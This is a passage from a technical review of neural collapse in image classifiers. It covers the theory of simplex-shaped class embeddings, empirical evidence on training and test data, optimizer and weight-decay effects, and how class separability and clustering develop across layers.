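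That conclusion depends on the penalties. Without them, training can still reach the simplex, but the path can be long and indirect. When Garrod and colleagues studied this case from their special starting points, the natural measures of distance from the simplex fell steadily with two or four classes, but with eight or more, some starting points led the embeddings away from it at first. Training can also stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time, because the gradients shrink exponentially as the logits grow. Garrod and colleagues found that ordinary small random starting values lead training toward the simplex, which may explain why such detours rarely appear in practice.

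### Why the head follows the class means

In the free model, minimising the loss produces self-duality along with the other properties. Papyan and colleagues prove that self-duality also follows from the first two properties alone, however they arise.

Suppose the embeddings have already collapsed to a simplex arrangement and only the head is still training. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues on fixed embeddings, the head tends in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which minimises Σ_c ‖w_c‖² subject to

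(w_c − w_k) · m_c ≥ 1 for every pair of different classes.

Adding up all these conditions, and using the fact that the vectors m_c sum to zero, gives the single condition

Σ_c w_c · m_c ≥ C − 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy it are proportional to the class means, w_c = s m_c. These weights also satisfy all the original conditions, because the simplex is symmetric and so all the margins are equal. For the three arrows of length one, s is 2/3, and each margin is (2/3) × (1 + 0.5) = 1.

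The network then chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the embedding. Measured from the global mean, the nearest-mean rule picks the class with the largest m_c · (h − μ_G) − ‖m_c‖²/2. All the m_c have equal length, so the last term is the same for every class and the rule picks the class with the largest m_c · (h − μ_G). This is also the class with the highest logit, provided that the biases cancel the effect of the global mean. Papyan and colleagues prove the same two consequences for squared error, a loss that measures the squared distance between the logits and a target vector.

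If the head's final shape is known in advance, there is little need to train it. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports that fixing a ResNet-18's head to a simplex arrangement and setting the number of embedding dimensions equal to the number of classes cut memory use by over 20% without reducing accuracy.

### The same optimum for a loss that compares pairs

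Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, ask whether a loss that compares examples directly favours a different arrangement. The supervised contrastive loss works on a batch, a small group of training examples. For an example i and another example j of the same class in the batch, it contains the term

−log( exp(h_i · h_j) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(h_i · h_k) ),

where k runs over all the other examples in the batch. The term falls as i and j become more similar and rises as i becomes more similar to anything else. The loss averages it over all the same-class partners of i and then adds up the results.

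Graf and colleagues prove that the supervised contrastive loss, which is designed to pull embeddings of the same class together, is minimised exactly when each class is a single point and the points form a simplex. They prove the same for cross-entropy when the embeddings have limited length and the head has weight decay. So in theory, the two losses lead to the same arrangement of embeddings.

The contrastive proof is harder because the best arrangement for one batch depends on how many examples of each class it contains. No arrangement is best for every batch, and the simplex is best only for the loss summed over all possible batches. Graf and colleagues checked their formula on three classes of four points each, which give 167,960 possible batches of nine. Numerical optimisation reached an average loss of 12.12016, and the formula gives 12.12015.

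Losses that share a minimum can still behave differently in training. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, once with cross-entropy and once with the contrastive loss. Cross-entropy fell to 0.000248, about three times its theoretical minimum of 0.0000764, and another 400,000 steps only reduced it to 0.000227. The network trained with the contrastive loss had tighter classes, and its class means were closer to a simplex.

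Graf and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Under cross-entropy, the number of steps needed to fit all the labels grew roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. Under the contrastive loss it grew faster, and with more than 80% random labels the network did not fit them all. They attribute the difference to interactions within a batch under the contrastive loss, where a wrong label puts an example into conflict with every other example that has the same label, whereas under cross-entropy it affects one term of the loss.

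### What the proofs assume

The simplex depends on classes of equal size, because the later steps of the argument weight all classes equally, and a common class contributes more to the training loss than a rare one. Variability collapse still holds when classes are unequal, since replacing embeddings with their class mean works for a class of any size. According to Garrod and colleagues, earlier work on unequal classes found that the best arrangement departs from the simplex by an amount that depends on the number of classes and how unequal they are.

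A simplex arrangement of C vectors also needs at least C − 1 dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes has enough, because its embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, but language models usually have far more possible next tokens than dimensions.

Something has to limit the size of the weights and embeddings, and the proofs differ in how they do this. *A Geometric Analysis* penalises the size of both, Lu and Steinerberger fix both lengths, and Graf and colleagues limit the length of the embeddings and penalise the size of the weights. A ReLU also changes the best arrangement. It excludes negative coordinates, so the embeddings can't form a simplex centred on the origin. Shifting the whole simplex until every coordinate is positive, and adjusting the biases to compensate, keeps the logits the same but makes the embeddings longer, which raises any penalty on their length.

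### Putting the data back

The main objection to the unconstrained features model is that its embeddings don't depend on the inputs. The model predicts the same simplex for photographs with correct labels, photographs with shuffled labels and images of pure noise. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* gives some support to this prediction for training examples, reporting that large networks show neural collapse even when trained on random labels. But a model without inputs can't predict the embedding of a new input. Wu and Mondelli (2025) make this point in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, and add that freely optimised embeddings change differently during training from those of a real network.

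Weight decay penalises the encoder's weights, and the weights needed to produce a given embedding depend on the data. The arrangement that minimises the penalised loss for a real encoder might therefore differ from the one that minimises it for free embeddings.

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) first studies free embeddings restricted to non-negative values, as after a ReLU, and then networks with two or three layers. Wu and Mondelli point out that it still penalises the embeddings instead of the weights. Other recent work replaces the free embeddings with a real encoder, using either ordinary weight decay or no penalty. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) do this for very deep networks in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. Wu and Mondelli do it for very wide networks, and Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) do it for a small network on simple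 data in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. Massion and colleagues keep the free embeddings but vary the target vectors that represent the classes.

| Work | Loss | Network | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massion and colleagues | Squared error | None (free embeddings) | At the minimum: variability collapse for any target vectors, self-duality only up to a rotation, a simplex for standard targets |
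| Súkeník and colleagues | Cross-entropy or squared error | Deep ResNets and transformers with weight decay | At the minimum: approximate variability collapse, equal spacing and self-duality |
| Wu and Mondelli | Squared error | Three layers, with an infinitely wide first layer | Through training: variability collapse only |
| Min and colleagues | Cross-entropy, or a two-class equivalent | Two layers with a ReLU, no weight decay | Through training: collapse of directions, class means at right angles, self-duality after centring |

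Squared error compares the logits with target vectors that someone has to choose, usually with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Massion and colleagues show that the embeddings of each class shrink to a point whatever the targets, by the same convexity argument as for cross-entropy. With the standard targets, the raw class means form a simplex if the penalty on the biases is weak, and the angles between them approach 90 degrees as that penalty grows. Rotating all the target vectors rotates the head's weights but leaves the embeddings unchanged. The head then no longer lines up with the class means, so self-duality under squared error partly reflects the choice of targets.

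Súkeník and colleagues show that a deep enough ResNet or transformer can arrange its embeddings with very little weight penalty. These networks consist of many blocks, each of which adds a small change to its input. Suppose that L blocks each multiply a number by 1 + x, and together must multiply it by e². Each block needs an x of about 2/L, so the squared weights add up to about L × (2/L)² = 4/L. That is 0.4 for ten blocks and 0.04 for a hundred. With enough blocks, this penalty becomes negligible and only the penalty on the head remains. The networks in the proof also end with layer normalisation, which gives every embedding the same length. The problem therefore reduces to the unconstrained features model with embeddings of fixed length, and the best deep network has to come close to that model's minimum. The remaining distance shrinks roughly like 1/√L.

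This is the most general answer to the objection so far, but it has limits. Blocks in practice usually contain two layers of weights, and for these the total weight-decay penalty no longer shrinks with depth. The proof for such blocks requires weight decay in the encoder to weaken as the network gets deeper, and Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which the best network does not collapse if that weight decay stays constant. The theorem also assumes that identical inputs have identical labels, so it does not cover ordinary language-model pretraining. Finally, it describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find, although in experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, gradient descent did produce stronger collapse in deeper networks.

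Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, affect which arrangement minimises the loss. Wu and Mondelli cite earlier work on unconstrained models with several layers after the free embeddings and no residual connections. With more than two classes, the minimum still had variability collapse but lost the simplex and self-duality, because arrangements that use fewer dimensions had a lower loss. According to Súkeník and colleagues, residual connections remove this problem because the extra blocks can pass a simplex through unchanged without adding to the loss.

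Wu and Mondelli study where training leads. They prove that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, each embedding is close to a constant times

Wᵀ(W Wᵀ)⁻¹ y,

where W is the matrix whose rows are the head's weight vectors and y is the target vector. This is the shortest embedding for which the head's output is exactly y. The input has dropped out of the formula, so all examples of a class end up in nearly the same place. They also prove that training by very small gradient steps reaches such points, and that for some well-separated kinds of data the error on new examples vanishes at the same time. The proof relies on squared error, and also on a noise-like penalty that ordinary training does not include.

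Min and colleagues analyse the setting closest to training with cross-entropy alone, but their result requires very orderly data, in which any two inputs from the same class have a positive inner product and any two from different classes have a negative one. Training starts from very small weights. In an early phase, the hidden units turn toward the inputs of particular classes until the embeddings of different classes are at right angles. The weights then grow in the direction that maximises the margin, which aligns the embeddings within each class.

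They line up in direction only. In the limit, the embedding of an input x from class c is

(s_c u_c · x) φ_c,

where φ_c is a direction that the whole class shares, u_c is the maximum-margin direction for that class's inputs and s_c is a constant. Two inputs with different values of u_c · x have embeddings of different lengths. The cosine between them is 1, but the class is stretched out along a ray, so it has perfect same-class similarity without tight clustering. Rescaling every embedding to length one would turn each class into a single point.

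## Do trained networks reach that arrangement, and does it hold on new data?

Image classifiers move toward the simplex arrangement on their training examples, but ordinary training usually ends before they reach it. On new examples, each class stays much more spread out, and there is little evidence that collapse itself makes a network more accurate.

### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet). They used three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and tried 25 learning rates for each pairing of family and dataset, or 10 for ImageNet. For each pairing, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

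Papyan and colleagues used a set-up close to what the theory assumes. Every class had the same number of training images, with ImageNet cut to 600 per class, and training included weight decay. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring training images. Training ran for 350 epochs (300 for ImageNet), continuing long after the networks had fitted nearly every training image. They call this late period the terminal phase and date its start from 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

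All four properties of neural collapse became more pronounced during training. The within-class spread, measured by Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C, kept falling well into the terminal phase. The centred class means became more equal in length, and the cosines between them approached −1/(C − 1). The head's weight vectors, after rescaling, moved closer to the class means. The head and the nearest-mean rule gave different predictions on fewer and fewer test images.

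Only the last of these measurements used test images, and it is weak evidence about clustering. The two rules can agree on an image even when its embedding is far from every class mean or when their answer is wrong. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports that they agreed whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the other three properties were present.

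*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the final ratio in these experiments was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. At a ratio of 1, embeddings vary about as much within a class as the class means vary among themselves, averaged over the directions in which the means differ. The ImageNet networks therefore moved toward collapse but remained far from it.

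Papyan and colleagues also compared test accuracy (in percent) at the start of the terminal phase and in the last epoch:

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
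| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. The smallest change to an image that altered the prediction also grew during the terminal phase, so the networks became harder to fool. Papyan and colleagues conclude that collapse improves both generalisation (performance on new data) and robustness.

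The comparison can't establish that, because other things changed during training along with collapse and accuracy. The learning rate, for example, dropped tenfold twice in each run. Choosing the networks by their last-epoch test error also favours the last-epoch figures.

### Collapse on new data

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define collapse separately for training and test data. Training collapse is variability collapse (NC1) on the training examples. For new data there are two versions:

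- Weak test collapse: every new embedding converges to one of C points, possibly the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse: every new embedding converges to the point of the class that the best possible classifier would choose.

Both versions must hold for training sets of any size. That rules out strong test collapse in practice, because a network trained on ten examples would have to reveal the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because one could add layers to a trained network that replace each embedding with a code for the predicted class. But ordinary networks have no such layers, and Hui and colleagues thought these networks were unlikely to turn a continuous range of inputs into C separate points.

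They tested this on five of the seven datasets, again with VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks and without augmentation. They trained each network for 80,000 steps, which brought its training loss close to zero. They then computed the simple variance ratio, Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B), separately on training and test images. For weak collapse, they replaced the class means with the centres found by k-means, a clustering algorithm that ignores the labels.

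On training images, the ratio usually fell to nearly zero, although VGG networks kept some spread on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test images, it stayed well above zero for every dataset and network. The weak version gave a lower value than the strong one for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but neither approached zero.

Training and test collapse can move in opposite directions, so at any realistic stopping point, the network with tighter training classes may have looser test classes. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the within-class spread fell on test images but rose on training images. The same happened with a VGG network on FashionMNIST. They stopped training at a fixed loss, and expect the training spread to vanish at every training-set size if training continues forever.

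Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapsed embeddings are a good starting point for another task. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, saved it at several stages, and then retrained each saved version to recognise all ten digits. The versions that had clustered their training classes more tightly were less accurate after retraining, and an experiment with animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 gave the same result. Those versions had also trained for longer on the first task, so the cause may be something else that changes with training time.

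They conclude that neural collapse is mainly about optimisation, meaning how a network fits its training examples, and may have limited relevance to generalisation.

### Does collapse make a network more accurate?

Collapse on the training set doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. The large networks in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* collapsed even when trained on random labels, from which a network can't learn anything about new images. Kothapalli also cites networks from that paper that all collapsed in training but differed in test accuracy. Collapse isn't necessary for accuracy on new data either. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained for less than one pass through a very large dataset never fits its training set closely, yet can match one that does.

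Collapse might still help in ordinary cases. The best argument for this comes from Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*. They prove an upper bound on the error rate that depends on how widely each class spreads. For two classes and a head without biases, the bound for one class is

error ≤ v / (v + m²),

where m is the distance from the class mean to the boundary, on the correct side, and v is the mean squared distance of the class's embeddings from their mean. If m is 3 and v is 1, at most 10% of the class can fall on the wrong side. Halving v lowers the limit to about 5%.

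Here v measures the spread on new data. Sakamoto and Sato prove a limit on how much it can differ from the spread on the training data, after rescaling by the largest embedding length. This limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples per class, but it grows with the size of the network's weights, so it may be large for a deep network.

They then studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. In a small network trained on MNIST from unusually large starting weights, the training spread fell at about the time that test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training set. Stronger weight decay made both happen sooner. In their theory, which assumes squared error, the delay occurs because the time needed for collapse grows like 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay,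 while the time needed to fit the data doesn't depend on λ.

However, weight decay could produce collapse and better accuracy independently of each other. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) tested this by encouraging collapse in some networks and preventing it in others, and both groups generalised equally well. When they steered networks away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, the networks generalised later. They also prove that collapse leads to a form of flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why collapse and good generalisation often appear together.

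*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports a second intervention, which varied the optimizer gradually between Adam and AdamW while keeping the total weight decay fixed. Adam adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Collapse became steadily stronger as the optimizer got closer to Adam, but validation accuracy hardly changed. The experiment used MNIST, where accuracy is so high that it has little room to differ.

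These interventions are better evidence than the accuracy gains Papyan and colleagues reported, because they change the degree of collapse deliberately, while in Papyan and colleagues' work it changed alongside everything else. They favour Hui and colleagues' conclusion and are also compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's bound, which limits the error when classes are tight on new data but doesn't imply that looser classes produce more errors.

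### What affects when collapse starts

*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports 3,900 training runs across six optimizers, two convolutional networks and three small image datasets. Weight decay was necessary for strong collapse within the 200 epochs of training. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, strengthened collapse under stochastic gradient descent. Two runs that differed only in momentum reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse, so how tightly each class clusters can't be judged from the training loss alone.

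The work concludes that AdamW prevents the full set of neural collapse properties from appearing together. With well-chosen settings, AdamW still produced classes as tight as any other optimizer's, and its class means were the closest to a simplex. But the head did not align with the class means, which may not matter to someone who only analyses the embeddings.

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, varied the network's design and training one factor at a time. Most of the experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST, trained first with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with squared error. Rupa counted a network as collapsed when Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) fell below 0.01:

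| Factor | Values tried | Average epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 380, 290, 297, never |
| Units per layer | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 383, 327, 310, 257 |
| Hidden layers | 5, 7 | 297, 340 |

Too little weight decay delayed collapse, and too much prevented it. Wider networks collapsed sooner. Rupa also reports that networks with three hidden layers collapsed fastest, at 250 epochs, but the criterion for networks with two or three layers was looser, at 0.05, so the results don't show that three-layer networks collapse faster than five-layer ones.

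The activation function, which each unit applies to its output, affected how far collapse went. Networks with ReLU or the similar LeakyReLU got below 0.01. Among networks with smooth activation functions, those with Tanh or GELU reached only 0.05, and those with SiLU did not reliably reach 0.05.

Collapse also coincided with a particular average embedding length. In the basic MNIST network, the average fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse. The length at collapse varied little between runs of the same design on the same data, but it was 5.87 for a ResNet-20 on MNIST. To test whether length triggers collapse, Rupa multiplied the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or by 3 before the squared-error phase. In both cases the embeddings returned to nearly the same length, and collapse did not happen significantly earlier or later. Rupa concludes that the length is a sign of collapse,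 not a cause.

This length probably depends on the loss. Squared error has fixed targets, which set a scale for the embeddings. A simple calculation that treats the embeddings as free variables gives a length of about √((C − 1)/C), or 0.95 for ten classes. Cross-entropy has no fixed targets, so the same threshold may not apply.

### How far ordinary training gets

Rupa needed the second phase because cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse. In a single run of 600 epochs with Adam, the network fitted the training set within 20 epochs, but its variance ratio never fell below 0.076 and ended at 0.114. At that value, the typical distance from a training embedding to its class mean is about a third of the typical distance from a class mean to the centre (√0.114 ≈ 0.34), so the classes form well-separated clusters but have not collapsed to points.

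Results elsewhere vary widely, partly because the measures differ. All the values below are for training images and cross-entropy:

| Work | Dataset and optimizer | Measure | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues | MNIST, SGD | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | about 0.0001 |
| *Optimizer choice matters* | FashionMNIST, SGD | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | 0.05 |
| *Optimizer choice matters* | FashionMNIST, AdamW | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | 0.20 |
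| Rupa | MNIST, Adam | Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B) | 0.114 |
| Papyan and colleagues | ImageNet, SGD | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C | above 1 |

Training often tightens the classes more than it moves them toward a simplex. In the FashionMNIST run with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the measure of within-class spread fell by 99.3% from its starting value, while the measure of distance from a simplex fell by 63%. There is no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed, so *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* compares each run's values with the starting value and the lowest value in any run.

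Networks in practical use probably stop further from that arrangement, because their training normally includes data augmentation. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* points out that augmentation adds variation within each class and so works against complete collapse.

Measuring how a network arranges new inputs requires held-out examples, which are labelled examples that the network did not train on. Papyan and colleagues' DenseNet fitted at least 99.6% of its ImageNet training images but classified only 62.38% of the test images correctly in the last epoch. Almost every training embedding was therefore on its own class's side of the head's boundaries, while more than a third of the test embeddings were on another class's side. A clustering score from the training images would not reflect those test errors. Computing the score on both sets, with the same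 formula and number of examples per class, shows how much of the clustering carries over to new data.

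## At which layer do the classes separate?

In a trained image classifier, the classes become gradually more linearly separable from the first layers to the last, but images of the same class usually cluster only near the output. A linear probe can therefore often predict an image's class from a middle layer where most of the image's nearest neighbours belong to other classes.

### Probe accuracy from layer to layer

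Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 that had already learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a separate probe on the output of each of its 16 blocks. Each block produces many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations. They reduced every channel to a single number, so that a probe had as many features as the block had channels. The table shows the share of validation images that each probe got wrong:

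| Blocks | Features per probe | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rose only once, by 0.01. Most of the improvement comes from what the layers compute, although later probes also had more features, which alone could have made them more accurate. The error hardly changed the first two times the number of features doubled, and it fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks 8 to 13, where the number of features stayed the same.

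Later layers can't contain more information about the class than earlier ones, because the network calculates them from the earlier ones. The later layers only put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Cross-entropy directly trains the network to make the classes separable at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio regard any separability in the middle layers as a by-product.

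Some of the separation doesn't require training. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small convolutional network for MNIST before training it, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers. The largest drop came at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every layer but one.

### How a layer makes classes separable

An affine map can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already, because any hyperplane that separates them after the map corresponds to one that separated them before it. Any gain in linear separability therefore has to come from the ReLU.

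Suppose one class has the values −0.5 and 0.5 on a line, and the other has −2 and 2. No single threshold separates them. A layer with two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), sends the first class to (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) and the second to (0, 2) and (2, 0). The line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates these points by class.

Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, call this operation a fold because it bends the line at zero into an unused second dimension. They argue that folding is the main way feed-forward networks create separability, and that each layer folds a shape that earlier layers have folded. They tested the idea on a network that classifies poker hands, a task on which a linear classifier does little better than chance. Silencing ten units whose responses showed signs of folding reduced accuracy much more than silencing ten other units.

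Wei and colleagues use the same pairing of x and −x in a proof. The two coordinates sum to zero before the activation function, and afterwards their sum grows with the distance of x from zero. The proof shows that a layer with enough such pairs will separate a given set of examples from a class without losing any existing separation, provided the data meet certain conditions on their shape. An arbitrary layer has no such guarantee, and its activation function can undo earlier separation.

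Their measure, directional linear separability, is computed for one class at a time. Of all the flat boundaries that keep the whole class on one side, it uses the one with the fewest examples of other classes on that side. The score is one minus the ratio of those examples to the number of examples in the class. It reaches 1 only if a flat boundary can separate the class from all the others. The measure is directional because swapping the class with the rest can change the score.

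Wei and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, using all the training images of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In all but the first two of the untrained network's 12 feed-forward blocks, they found perfect boundaries for 16 to 47 classes just before the activation function and for 101 to 111, more than half, just after it. After 20 epochs of training, the count after the activation function was 177 in every block. These counts are minimums because the search can miss boundaries.

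### Separability from dimension alone

As the first section noted, a flat boundary can split up to d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on) in d dimensions, whatever their labels. To see why, take 2,000 such points with 4,096 numbers each, and give each example a target y_i of +1 or −1 according to its label. A boundary that separates the labels exists if some weights w and bias b satisfy

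w · h_i + b = y_i for every example i.

This is a system of 2,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, and it has a solution for every possible labelling.

Separability doesn't disappear immediately beyond d + 1 points. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the share of all two-class labellings of N points in general position that a flat boundary can separate:

(1/2^(N−1)) Σ_{k=0}^{d} (N−1 choose k).

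| Examples in 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

With two equally common labels, perfect separation on the probe's own training examples means little unless there are clearly more than two examples per dimension. Early convolutional layers are especially prone to this problem. Alain and Bengio note that some layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million features, more than the number of ImageNet training images. They trained the probes for those layers on a random subset of the features.

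Held-out examples are the most important control, because a probe that has only memorised random labels will do no better than chance on them. However, held-out accuracy can understate class separation, because a probe trained on few examples with many features may overfit even though a good linear boundary exists.

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows how much of its training accuracy comes from dimension alone. If it fits shuffled labels as well as real ones, its training accuracy does not measure class separation.

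An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the separation comes from the data and random layers. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST experiment, a probe with 98% held-out accuracy would pass the other two checks, but probes on random layers reach that accuracy too. A probe trained on the raw input is also useful. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* reports that MNIST is unexpectedly separable in its raw pixels, and suggests this is because nearby images tend to have the same label.

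These problems affect how one should read the experiments of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*. They tracked eight kinds of network during training, mostly on telling airplanes from cars. Their measure uses every difference a − b between an example a of one class and an example b of the other. The classes are separable if some direction ω has a positive inner product with all these differences. The score for a direction is

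|Σ ω · (a − b)| / Σ |ω · (a − b)|,

which equals 1 if ω separates the classes. The score rose and fell with training accuracy, and layers closer to the output had higher scores.

For the larger networks, Zhang and colleagues computed the score on 500 images in layers with very many activations. The best possible ω would probably have given a score of 1 almost everywhere, whatever the labels. To save computation, they instead used the direction from one class mean to the other. This avoids scores of 1 almost everywhere, but the score no longer measures separability alone. In the first section's example, class A is at (1, ±10) and class B is at (−1, ±10). Adding each point's second coordinate to its first leaves the classes separable but lowers the score along the line between their means from 1 to 0.18. The curves therefore probably reflect both separability and clustering.

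Zhang and colleagues also prove that separability and training accuracy rise together in a network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the head is always optimal, so training accuracy is the accuracy of the best linear boundary. Their theorems on width and depth give an upper limit on the probability that a random layer improves separability, but a higher limit doesn't make improvement more likely. They acknowledge that they could not derive the kind of bound they wanted.

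### Clusters appear later

Distance-based measures of class separation change at different layers for different datasets. Schilling and colleagues computed their generalized discrimination value, which is about 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for well-separated classes, at every layer of fully connected networks. On MNIST, the value began to fall at the first layer. It first stayed level or rose for about two layers on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and about five on CIFAR-10. The value then fell quickly for five layers on each dataset, to about −0.4 on MNIST, −0.3 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.1 on CIFAR-10, and afterwards changed slowly or not at all.

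Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve on CIFAR-10. Adding layers extended the curve rather than spreading the same change over more layers.

Clustering by class can also increase without labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which learns to model its inputs, on MNIST images alone, and the discrimination value improved for about 30 layers. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network without labels on images of airplanes and cars, the classes became less separable than they were in the raw pixels. The effect probably depends on how closely the main differences between images match the classes.

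Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured how thoroughly the classes mix using the soft nearest neighbor loss. The loss is based on picking a random neighbour of each example, with closer neighbours more likely. It equals minus the log of the probability that the neighbour has the same label, averaged over examples. As with nearest-neighbour agreement, a low loss doesn't require one cluster per class.

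In a ResNet that Frosst and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the mixing of classes stayed about the same or increased during training in the first three groups of layers. In the last group, it fell steadily only in the final layer. In the group's other layers, it dropped early in training and then rose again. On MNIST, it fell at every layer, probably because the digits are already easy to separate in the pixels.

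Frosst and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded mixing of classes in the hidden layers. Average test accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Clustering in the middle layers evidently isn't necessary for good classification, which fits Alain and Bengio's view that the training objective doesn't require class structure there.

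Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) report the sharpest change, in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. They passed 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, through a ResNet-152 and found each image's 30 nearest neighbours at different layers. At layer 142, on average only 10% of an image's neighbours belonged to its class. This share rose to 72% within about ten layers. Other ResNets and VGG networks showed the same late rise. Some class structure existed before the rise, since 10% is already about 30 times the 0.3% expected by chance with 300 classes.

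Doimo and colleagues also looked for density peaks, regions where embeddings are more crowded than in the surroundings, without using the labels:

| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Many smaller ones, including groups of dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles |
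| 152 | About one per class |

The network thus first discarded a grouping that was useless for the task, then formed broad categories, and split them into the target classes only near the end. At layer 34, a few very simple images, such as a dot on a plain background, were among the nearest neighbours of many others. One of them was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. A nearest-neighbour search in that layer would return the same few images for most queries.

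Smaller networks show the same general trend. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) examines networks with three convolutional and two fully connected layers on three sets of small images. The share of same-class neighbours rose toward the output. The paper identified neighbours in UMAP maps of the activations. UMAP reduces data to fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, so the scores may not match those in the original space.

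The same study disabled some units in the first convolutional layer of a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters. The share of same-class neighbours hardly changed in the hidden layers, but the output layer no longer kept the misclassified images in separate clusters. Good clusters in a hidden layer therefore don't guarantee that the rest of the network will classify those images correctly.

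### Why separability can come first

As in the four-point example, directions that a probe can ignore may dominate the distances between examples. The classes can therefore be nearly separable many layers before same-class examples are closest to each other.

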